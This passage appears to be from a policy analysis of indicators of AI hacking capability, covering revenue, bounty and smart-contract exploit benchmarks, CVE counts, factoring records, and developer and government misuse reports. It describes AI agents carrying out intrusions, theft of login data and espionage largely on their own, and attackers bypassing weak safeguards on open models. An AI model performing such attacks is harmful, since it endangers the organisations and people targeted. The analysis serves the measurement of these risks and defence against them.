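A much larger error occurred in September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the *Financial Times* put the end-of-September figure close to $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, describes conflicting accounts of where the extra $20 billion came from. The *Financial Times* attributed it to investors who were trying to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's, *The Information* traced it to one unnamed investor's estimate, and Reuters said that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure at an event. Even the earlier report of $40 billion for August included revenue from Microsoft that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

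Researchers have few sources for a private company's revenue, so Epoch AI builds its revenue series from company disclosures and media reports. Anthropic now has to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and misstating revenue there carries legal penalties, unlike misstating a benchmark score. But even accurately reported revenue can grow without any improvement in the model, if the company offers discounts, spends more on sales or shows advertisements.

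### Flat sales and twelve break-ins

OpenAI's autumn sales are evidence against using revenue as an indicator of danger. Sales were flat from the end of September to the end of November. Landymore blames the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, but the model came out only in mid-November, so it can't explain the first half of the stall. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in all 12 of its runs, and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra. Anyone judging the models' hacking skill by OpenAI's revenue would have missed this progress.

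Revenue is also a poor sign of dangerous capability when the most capable model isn't widely sold. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which had far outscored every public model on ExploitBench, from general release. Any revenue from the few approved customers would be hard to detect in the accounts of a company that was selling coding agents worldwide.

Revenue is a more misleading measure for open-weight models, because their developers get no payment when a criminal runs one on a rented machine. You and Bye note that every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese labs that make the best open-weight models, had annualized revenue below $1 billion at last report. OpenAI passed that mark in 2023. Revenue alone would therefore place the Chinese labs about three years behind, but their best models trail by months.

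High revenue can also be mistaken for dangerous capability. An app that writes birthday messages and earns $5 billion a year from a hundred million users would have several times the revenue of any Chinese lab but would be no use to a hacker. Real companies are moving somewhat in this direction. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that its advertising business was growing rapidly, and advertising revenue depends on how many people see the ads. Customers also don't necessarily want the strongest model. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) highlights figures from a *Financial Times* story on that problem, published in a summer when Anthropic's total revenue was rising rapidly.

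Revenue broken down by product would be more informative. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and says it had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by February 2026. Because coding and hacking skills overlap, rising spending on coding agents is at least weak evidence about hacking ability. Revenue from security products would be better evidence, and OpenAI says it sees commercial opportunities there.

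Skeptics doubt that spending on AI shows that it works. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes Apollo Global's chief economist, who sees no financial payoff from AI for American companies outside technology and no sign of faster productivity growth. A contributor to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the revenue so far could also reflect an investment bubble, or narrow products that are useful but don't lead to general intelligence.

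The bubble explanation looks weak for customers who pay by usage and keep increasing their spending, though companies sometimes pay for years before they admit that a tool isn't helping. The point about narrow products is stronger, but a model that is excellent at software and mediocre at everything else would still be very dangerous to computer networks.

### Paying for the next model

Revenue is more convincing as a clue to future AI capability. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. In that loop, it doesn't matter much whether today's revenue comes from professional work such as banking or casual uses such as writing birthday messages.

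According to Rijo, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at a set of contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Tully also reports that the company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. At the later ratio, a company can pay for a much larger training run out of its own sales.

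But AI companies can also pay for training with investors' money. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in one round in May, nearly four times its revenue for the whole third quarter. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, by Landymore's account, and still kept training frontier models. So for at least a year or two, a company's cash and computing contracts are a better guide than its sales to how large a model it can train. The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI's flat revenue has already begun to make investors reluctant, but any effect on its models could take a year or more to appear.

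Even then, a forecaster can infer from more computing power only that models in general will probably improve, not which dangerous skill will improve first or when. Lawmakers have started using revenue to identify the companies worth watching, but someone still has to test those companies' models.

### Bounties as a test score

Pricing a harmful skill itself can measure the danger more directly while still relying on what buyers actually pay. For example, many software companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who report security flaws. The amount shows roughly what the flaw was worth to a real buyer.

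BountyBench (Andy Zhang, Joey Ji, Celeste Menders and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 25 real software systems with 40 flaws that earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. In each task, an agent must find a flaw, attack one it already knows about, or repair one. A program checks the result, and the benchmark values each success at finding or repairing a flaw at the bounty paid for it.

The first agents were much better at repairing flaws than finding them. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422, and an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully attacked 67.5% of those it was told about. But the best agents found only 5% (two out of 40) on their own. In a later round, Codex CLI with OpenAI's o3 model found five, worth $3,720. Newer models would presumably do far better, as they have on other hacking tests.

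The dollar figures don't always reflect how hard the flaws were to find. In the first round, three agents found two flaws each but earned $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. The later agent found two and a half times as many flaws as the first round's top earner but made only 55% more money. Companies set bounties according to how much damage a flaw could do and how much they can afford, so a trivial mistake in a rich company's login page may pay more than a subtle one in a volunteer project. A high dollar score can therefore reflect either skill or luck in finding an easy flaw that paid well.

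Scoring by dollar value may be acceptable for estimating harm, since a simple trick that does great damage is still a serious threat. It is a real drawback for tracking skill, especially on a benchmark with 40 tasks and a top prize of $30,485, where one success can outweigh dozens of others. Reporting the number of successes alongside the dollar total largely solves the problem.

Bounties also leave out most of the harm a flaw can cause. A hospital that loses its records for a month suffers far more than the few thousand dollars a researcher might have earned for reporting the flaw. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to address this by having security experts translate BountyBench performance into the number, success rate and cost of attacks. The experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers diverged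 more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the translation is least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones policymakers most need it for.

### Money in simulated contracts

Smart contracts allow a more direct measurement. They are blockchain programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically, so a flaw in one can have an exact cash value. Testers copy part of the blockchain to an isolated machine, let the agent attack the copy, and count how much it would have stolen.

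Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published the best-known test of this kind in December 2025 as *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. They collected 405 smart contracts that real thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. To rule out memorized answers, they separately examined attacks from after the models' training data ended. In those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together could have stolen up to $4.6 million. The researchers calculated that the best models' simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

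That growth is fast, but a few large contracts can dominate the total. On one problem, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million. A pass-or-fail score would rate the two models equal on that problem, so the dollar value captures a real difference in how thoroughly they attacked. But about three quarters of the $4.6 million came from that problem alone. Xiao and colleagues found that takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held at the time, and little on how complicated its code was. The same attack would also be worth twice as much if the cryptocurrency's price doubled, even though it required no more skill.

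The researchers then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694. These finds were better evidence of skill than the millions of dollars from old cases because nobody had already shown that there was anything to find. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476 in model fees, so an attacker would have roughly broken even.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a related test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It uses about 120 flaws from 40 professional audits, and measures both how many an agent finds and the audit rewards for those flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 72% of the attack tasks, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, released six months earlier.

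Cost is the measure most worth keeping from these tests. If model prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the search that cost $3,476 would cost about $270 a year later. A crime that had only broken even would become very profitable, at least until defenders ran the same search first. The same price cut would reduce the developer's revenue unless customers bought 13 times as much, so a government that tracked revenue could see a slowdown in the same year that theft became cheap.

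## Vulnerability records and other traces of defensive use

GPT-5's search of 2,849 smart contracts would have cost $3,476 whether a thief or an auditor ran it. Both have to find a flaw before they can act on it. The thief then builds an exploit, meaning a working attack on the flaw, and keeps it secret, while the auditor reports the flaw so that someone can fix it. Defenders' reports are therefore a public record of a skill that attackers also need, and they can appear before any break-in happens.

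Defensive and offensive work overlap only partly. Defenders often have the source code and permission to look, and they want to find every flaw. An attacker needs only one good flaw but still has to exploit it. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can often write the exploits too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that its Claude Mythos Preview model found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The model also built an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

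### From a bug to a CVE entry

Most public counts of software flaws come from the CVE catalog (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a regularly updated dataset, explains how entries are made. A flaw typically goes through four steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker.
2. An approved organization, usually the maker or a security research group, assigns it a CVE number.
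3. That organization or a third party rates its severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how complex the attack is and what access the attacker needs. A score of 7.0 or more is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.
4. The organization publishes the entry, usually once a fix is available.

Entries in the vulnerability catalog don't have to mention AI. In its security notice for the Firefox 150 browser, Mozilla (2026) credits one high-impact flaw to seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Other entries credit only a person, who may or may not have used a model. A rise in entries therefore includes flaws found by any method, and the share found with AI has to be inferred.

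### Five times the old record

Epoch AI counts high- and critical-severity vulnerability records from 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. It leaves out other publishers because some of their submissions are unreliable. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the highest monthly count was about 490. The 21 organizations published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July.

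Epoch's figures for later months cover every publisher in the catalog, so they run higher, but they show that the rise continued.

| Month (2026) | Critical | High | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 415 | 1,490 | 1,905 |
| March | 620 | 2,306 | 2,926 |
| April | 557 | 2,004 | 2,561 |
| May | 673 | 2,574 | 3,247 |
| June | 928 | 3,197 | 4,125 |
| July | 1,313 | 4,109 | 5,422 |
| August | 1,814 | 5,231 | 7,045 |
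| September | 1,557 | 6,192 | 7,749 |
| October | 1,610 | 6,881 | 8,491 |

October's total was about five times that of October 2025. By November 21, publishers had added another 5,986, which is roughly October's daily pace.

Entries for critical vulnerabilities peaked in August, while entries for high-severity ones kept rising. The worst flaws may be running out, or defenders may have dealt with them first. In a September post listed under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that counts will keep rising as AI gets better at finding flaws, then fall as it runs out of flaws to find. Microsoft had just fixed about 972 vulnerabilities in one month, a record, up from 570 two months earlier.

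If Schneier is right, the CVE count will eventually fall even as models get better at hacking. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* suggests that models could cause a "discovery boom" by uncovering flaws that have built up over years. Once defenders have cleared that backlog, even a much better model will have less to find. A government that used the count to measure hacking skill could then wrongly conclude from a drop of half that the danger had passed.

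### A model that few people could use

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview publicly because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software. By May 22, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

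Vulnerability records have an advantage here over revenue and public usage data. The catalog may even have shown the effects of Mythos Preview before the public had heard of it. Mantell and Stewart date its release to partners to late March, and March set a record for high- and critical-severity entries across all publishers. Epoch AI thinks bug-hunting before the announcement may have contributed. But an outsider who noticed the March figure at the time could not have known whether a new model was part of the reason.

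Mozilla provides the clearest comparison between two models. According to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview, about 12 times as many. Mythos Preview found these after Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus found.

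The two searches weren't equally thorough, though. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* describes the Opus search as more modest in scope, at nearly 6,000 files. Mozilla also said its team had been working "around the clock" on AI bug-hunting since February. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, according to VPN Central's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April*. The 152 outside the main Mythos batch came from outside reports, other AI models, conventional testing and further Mythos findings. The new model probably accounts for much of the jump from 22 to 271, but nobody has published what each search cost, so the increase doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 12 times as skilled.

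### From 37,966 candidates to 230 CVEs

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a dashboard that follows each finding from discovery to repair (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the dashboard's November figures, which cover all Claude models, with the May figures reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Growth |
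|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6× |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5× |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2× |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5× |

The number of patches rose to more than six times its earlier level in under six months, while the number of candidates grew by about two thirds, so patch counts alone overstate how much more productive the models became. Most of the difference comes from people catching up with a backlog. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates by November, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

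Patch counts also depend heavily on who owns the code. In the three weeks before May 22, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was over 20 times as many patches as came from the open-source scan with Mythos Preview. The business customers were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

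The CVE catalog records even less of this work. Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers by November, fewer than one for every 160 candidates. A separate catalog run by GitHub, the code-hosting site, had entries for 503 findings, some of which also had CVE numbers. Maintainers fixed other flaws without publishing anything.

The candidate count is more current but less reliable. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. The model also overrates severity. By May, reviewers had agreed with its rating for only 62.4% of 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical.

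Anthropic sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers of findings. But it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, which makes findings hard to invent after the fact. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

### Slow publication and changing habits

By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. A flaw found on April 10 and patched two weeks later would become public around June 8, and one that nobody patched would become public on July 9. This timing fits the jump in June and July. But Anthropic had released a stronger model, Mythos 5, in early June, so part of July's record reflected the abilities of its predecessor. Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its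 models can do.

Publishers also change what they record. The Linux kernel project gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and began giving them to thousands of routine bug fixes. Across all publishers, monthly entries of all severities rose from 2,779 that February to 4,991 in May, then fell to 2,512 in September. Swings this large occurred two years before Mythos Preview, so little can be concluded from any single month's count.

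Severity ratings also add noise. In January 2022, 47% of new entries had no severity score, compared with about 5% in October 2026. Scoring more entries raises the number of high-severity ones even if the software is no worse, which makes comparisons across several years unreliable. Scores also change after publication. Revisions raised Epoch AI's record before Mythos Preview from about 440 to 490. These effects are far too small to explain a fivefold rise within a year, but they could easily account for a difference of 10 or 20%.

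### Better models or more searching

The harder problem is that defenders were searching much more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, points out that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free model use and that OpenAI was funding a similar program. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much to run them. Nine days before that analysis came out, Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

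Epoch AI treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and the evidence for a leap is much stronger for exploitation. On Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims by some skeptics that the two models were equally good often relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

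Epoch AI could not identify a public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to be useful. The other evidence is mixed. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got results from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools were already very good. That's plausible, but curl may also have had so few flaws left that even a very capable model would have found little.

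The startup AISLE claimed that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the flaw they spotted in the FreeBSD operating system was a textbook case. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, the models mostly failed even when AISLE's researchers pointed them to the right function. The reply seems right to separate recognition from search, because a model that can identify a flaw in a piece of code it is given may still be useless at finding that piece among thousands.

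Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that nobody knows how much better it is than older models on the same budget. Its clearest advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. The CVE count is therefore good evidence that AI can find serious flaws on a huge scale, but it doesn't reliably show how much one model improved on the last. The count also leaves out exploitation, which attackers need and where the evidence that Mythos Preview leads older models is strongest.

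### What flaws per dollar would show

The number of published flaws is roughly the product of three things:

flaws published = money spent searching × real flaws found per dollar × share published

Only the middle term depends on the model's skill, and it also falls as the easy flaws run out. If 200 organizations search instead of 50, each spending the same amount and finding flaws at the same rate, the count quadruples with no change in the model.

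To isolate skill, testers could give an old and a new model the same budget to search the same frozen copy of some large programs. Reviewers who don't know which model produced each report would then count the distinct, real flaws. The copy needs to stay unrepaired, because otherwise the second model could find only the flaws the first one missed. The code should also contain flaws that nobody had published when either model was trained. Anthropic has an internal test that may be close to this design, but it is private and also measures exploitation. Repeating the $3,476 smart-contract search on the same 2,849 contracts with a newer model would be a cheap start.

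The budget should include human review. Suppose two models each find nine real flaws for $1,000 in fees, but the older model also raises 21 false alarms and the newer model raises one. If each report costs $500 to check, each real flaw costs about $1,780 to find and confirm with the older model and about $670 with the newer one. The models would look equal in a test that counted only model fees. The newer model is far better for a defender short of reviewers, and an attacker with limited time would benefit from the same improvement.

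### Two factoring records in 16 days

Records for breaking small encryption keys avoid the review bottleneck. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, or recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991, as Scientific American recounts, the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Anyone can check an answer instantly by multiplying the two primes.

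The 829-bit factoring record had stood since February 2020. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Lu works at the AI coding company Cognition, and kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that AI agents helped. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

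Even when anyone can check an answer, it is weak evidence of who or what deserves the credit. At first, Lu gave almost no details of the method beyond what may have been a joke about pencil and paper. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to around 1,100 graphics chips running at once, and few people outside an AI company have that many to spare. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the chips would otherwise have been idle. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to them.

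The records show that AI agents can do difficult engineering on specialist software, which is relevant to hacking, but they aren't evidence of a mathematical advance. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the question, calls them faster engineering and estimates that a standard 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. Factoring such a key at the same efficiency would take around a trillion GPU-years.

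### Weaknesses that outsiders hadn't seen

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before any AI model found them. They don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat, and they are withholding their methods.

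There is strong evidence that the discovery is real. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", and the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, which suggests the discovery is not a publicity stunt.

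No outside indicator gave early warning, though. Sales and public usage data can't cover unreleased models. The CVE catalog lists flaws in particular products, and the factoring records pointed to better engineering. The best public clue came from a developer, Anthropic, in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use, but a careful reader could have guessed that stronger models would go further.

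Outsiders still can't work out how long the warning took to reach them, because the companies give the timing only as "recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. The secrecy is sensible, since it gives defenders time to switch. But the public learned of this skill only because two companies chose to report it to a government, which then chose to issue a warning. A foreign laboratory or spy agency that made the same discovery and wanted to use it would have strong reason to keep it secret.

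## Reports of observed misuse and incidents

Attackers have good reason to keep their abilities secret, but many use models that run on a developer's computers, where the developer can read their requests. Victims and the security firms they hire can see what an attack does to its target. Reports from developers, victims and security firms are more direct evidence of harm than test scores, usage logs or sales figures. But they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and nobody knows what share that is.

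### From a flagged account to a case study

A developer's threat report draws on accounts that broke the developer's rules. At Anthropic, automated filters flag some of these accounts, and a threat intelligence team finds others through investigations. The investigators work out what the user was trying to do, ban the account, and sometimes share what they learned with authorities and other companies. Anthropic then chooses a few cases to publish.

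*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The report therefore shows what some attackers managed to do with Claude, but not how often such misuse occurs. Anthropic did not publish these cases until September 10, up to nine months after it stopped the earliest.

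### 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them so that someone who builds a working attack tool still gets a substantial score even when there is no known victim. The total doesn't measure the model's skill, because it could rise if more determined criminals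 started using the same model.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts were split roughly evenly between the two periods, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Suppose investigators caught 335 higher-risk accounts and 665 low-risk ones in the first period, and attackers didn't change. For better detection alone to raise the higher-risk share to 56.1%, investigators would have to catch about 850 higher-risk accounts in the second period and still only 665 low-risk ones. They would have become about 2.5 times as good at finding higher-risk accounts and no better at finding the rest. Such a lopsided improvement is unlikely within six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real. Anthropic has since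 adjusted its filters to catch the highest-risk users, which will make any repeat of the study harder to interpret.

The techniques are better evidence of capability than the risk score. About two thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to write malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Between the two periods, use of Claude to find accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Work inside a live network is harder to plan than a phishing email, so this shift is modest evidence that the models had become more useful for difficult work.

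Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work that attackers once had to do themselves. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of attackers working without AI, so the gap may already have been small before attackers used AI.

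The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of danger. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts, but it received the maximum risk score because it had built software that let Claude carry out most of the operation by itself.

### Twice the detection, twice the cases

The number of cases a developer publishes depends on three things:

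published cases = attacks × share detected × share published

If better filters double the share of attacks a company detects, the number of published cases will double even if attacks haven't increased and the models are no better at hacking. The number will stay the same if attacks double but attackers hide well enough to halve the share detected.

A company may publish a fixed number of cases rather than a fixed share of what it finds. If it always writes up its ten most striking cases, they will look worse as detection improves, because it has more to choose from. If severity follows a bell curve, the worst ten of 100 cases are on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst ten of 200 are about 2.0 above it. A reader who compared the two reports would conclude that attacks were getting more serious when only detection had changed.

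A developer could largely solve this problem by running its current filters over old logs, so that it compares both periods by the same standard. It could also estimate how many malicious accounts it misses, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the automated filters find 200 malicious accounts, human investigators separately find 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The filters caught half of the accounts the investigators found. If they also caught half of all malicious accounts, there are about 400 in total, and the company has missed 150. The true number is probably higher, since attackers who evade the filters are often good at evading people too.

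### Nothing found on the strongest models

Every hacking operation in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Mythos Preview had led the public hacking tests in April, so a lack of reported misuse doesn't mean that a model lacks hacking skill.

Safeguards are one likely reason, since Anthropic says they greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking work. Another is limited access, because only approved organizations could use Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

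Lack of interest from criminals is a weaker explanation, because one Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says all of them failed.

Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic missed some misuse. Attackers who steal a customer's access key can hide among that customer's ordinary requests. Anthropic describes a lone activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month using only stolen keys, though with other Claude models.

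The cases involving weaker models are still useful evidence because they set a minimum for what those models could do in criminals' hands. Anthropic says that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. In one, criminals took login data belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another group, which included two undergraduates in China, targeted around 50 organizations. Its automated search found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, though these may turn out not to be real.

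Misuse can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket, then test-fired it, apparently without success. Most of the influence campaigns in the same report attracted little or no real engagement. Counting these cases as equivalent to a successful break-in would exaggerate what people had achieved by misusing AI.

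### AI as one tool among several

OpenAI's threat reports, published since early 2024, describe less dramatic uses of AI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that attackers mostly added AI to their existing methods. For example, a scam network apparently in Cambodia wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Better scam messages may well cause harm, but they are almost no evidence that a model can break into a network.

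These reports are hard to compare with Anthropic's from September 2026 because the companies have different customers and choose which cases to report, and Anthropic is especially popular with programmers. The apparent rapid change from writing assistant to automated attacker is probably partly real, but a comparison within one company, such as the one by Guru and colleagues, is more reliable.

A single developer may not see a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. If two companies notice the same operation, both may report it, and someone adding up published cases will then count it twice.

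### Counts from governments and security firms

Incident counts from outside organizations don't depend on an AI developer's filters, and they include attacks that use open-weight models, which no developer can monitor. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). It attributed the rise to attack frameworks, software that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

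The agency saw more attacks but no new kinds of attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that the frameworks gave them no new capability. The frameworks are faster and more thorough than a human attacker, and cheap to run at scale. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect. The agency warned that this might change if future frameworks are built for stealth. The official count could then fall even as attacks increase, because fewer would be detected.

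In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says that many groups get by with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. One attacker gave an agent very basic instructions to break into a healthcare organization in Argentina, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes. A wave of such attacks is better evidence that older skills have become cheap and easy to use than that the best models have improved.

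The UK also counts its most serious cyber incidents. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate had stayed fairly steady since October 2025, although foreign governments had come to account for most of them. That figure predates the rise in September. Even an up-to-date count could miss a surge in smaller break-ins, since it covers only incidents of national significance.

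Security firms see many of the cases that governments don't. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that Sygnia, an Israeli company, realized it had hit its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on October 29. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, says that the underlying Reuters survey covered 16 firms, which reported increases in breaches of between 30% and 100%. Kobie opens by saying that breaches have doubled, but that matches only the top of the range. The firms blame AI, though they also profit from fear of attacks, and Kobie notes that not all of them agree that the industry is struggling to keep up.

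When firms turn victims away, the number of cases they handle stops tracking the number of attacks. Suppose a firm can take on 100 cases a month and receives 90 requests for help. If requests double to 180, its caseload rises only 11%, from 90 to 100. The number of requests would be a much better indicator, provided that analysts count each victim once, even if that victim calls five firms.

According to Martin, an FBI alert warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the attack framework that currently worries British officials most. Attackers reportedly used the same framework to break into the European Commission in October. Such warnings are good evidence that attackers are using AI, but they don't measure how often, and an agency may issue more of them simply because it has started paying attention.

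Public databases of AI incidents try to keep a running total. Most of their entries come from news stories, so they depend on what journalists choose to cover and what companies choose to disclose. An editor could log Anthropic's September report as one incident or as dozens. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) and The Next Web's article both cover that report, so a database that counted articles would record many of the same cases twice. These databases are useful for finding examples to investigate, but their totals are very weak evidence of how skilled AI is at hacking.

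### What AI contributed to an attack

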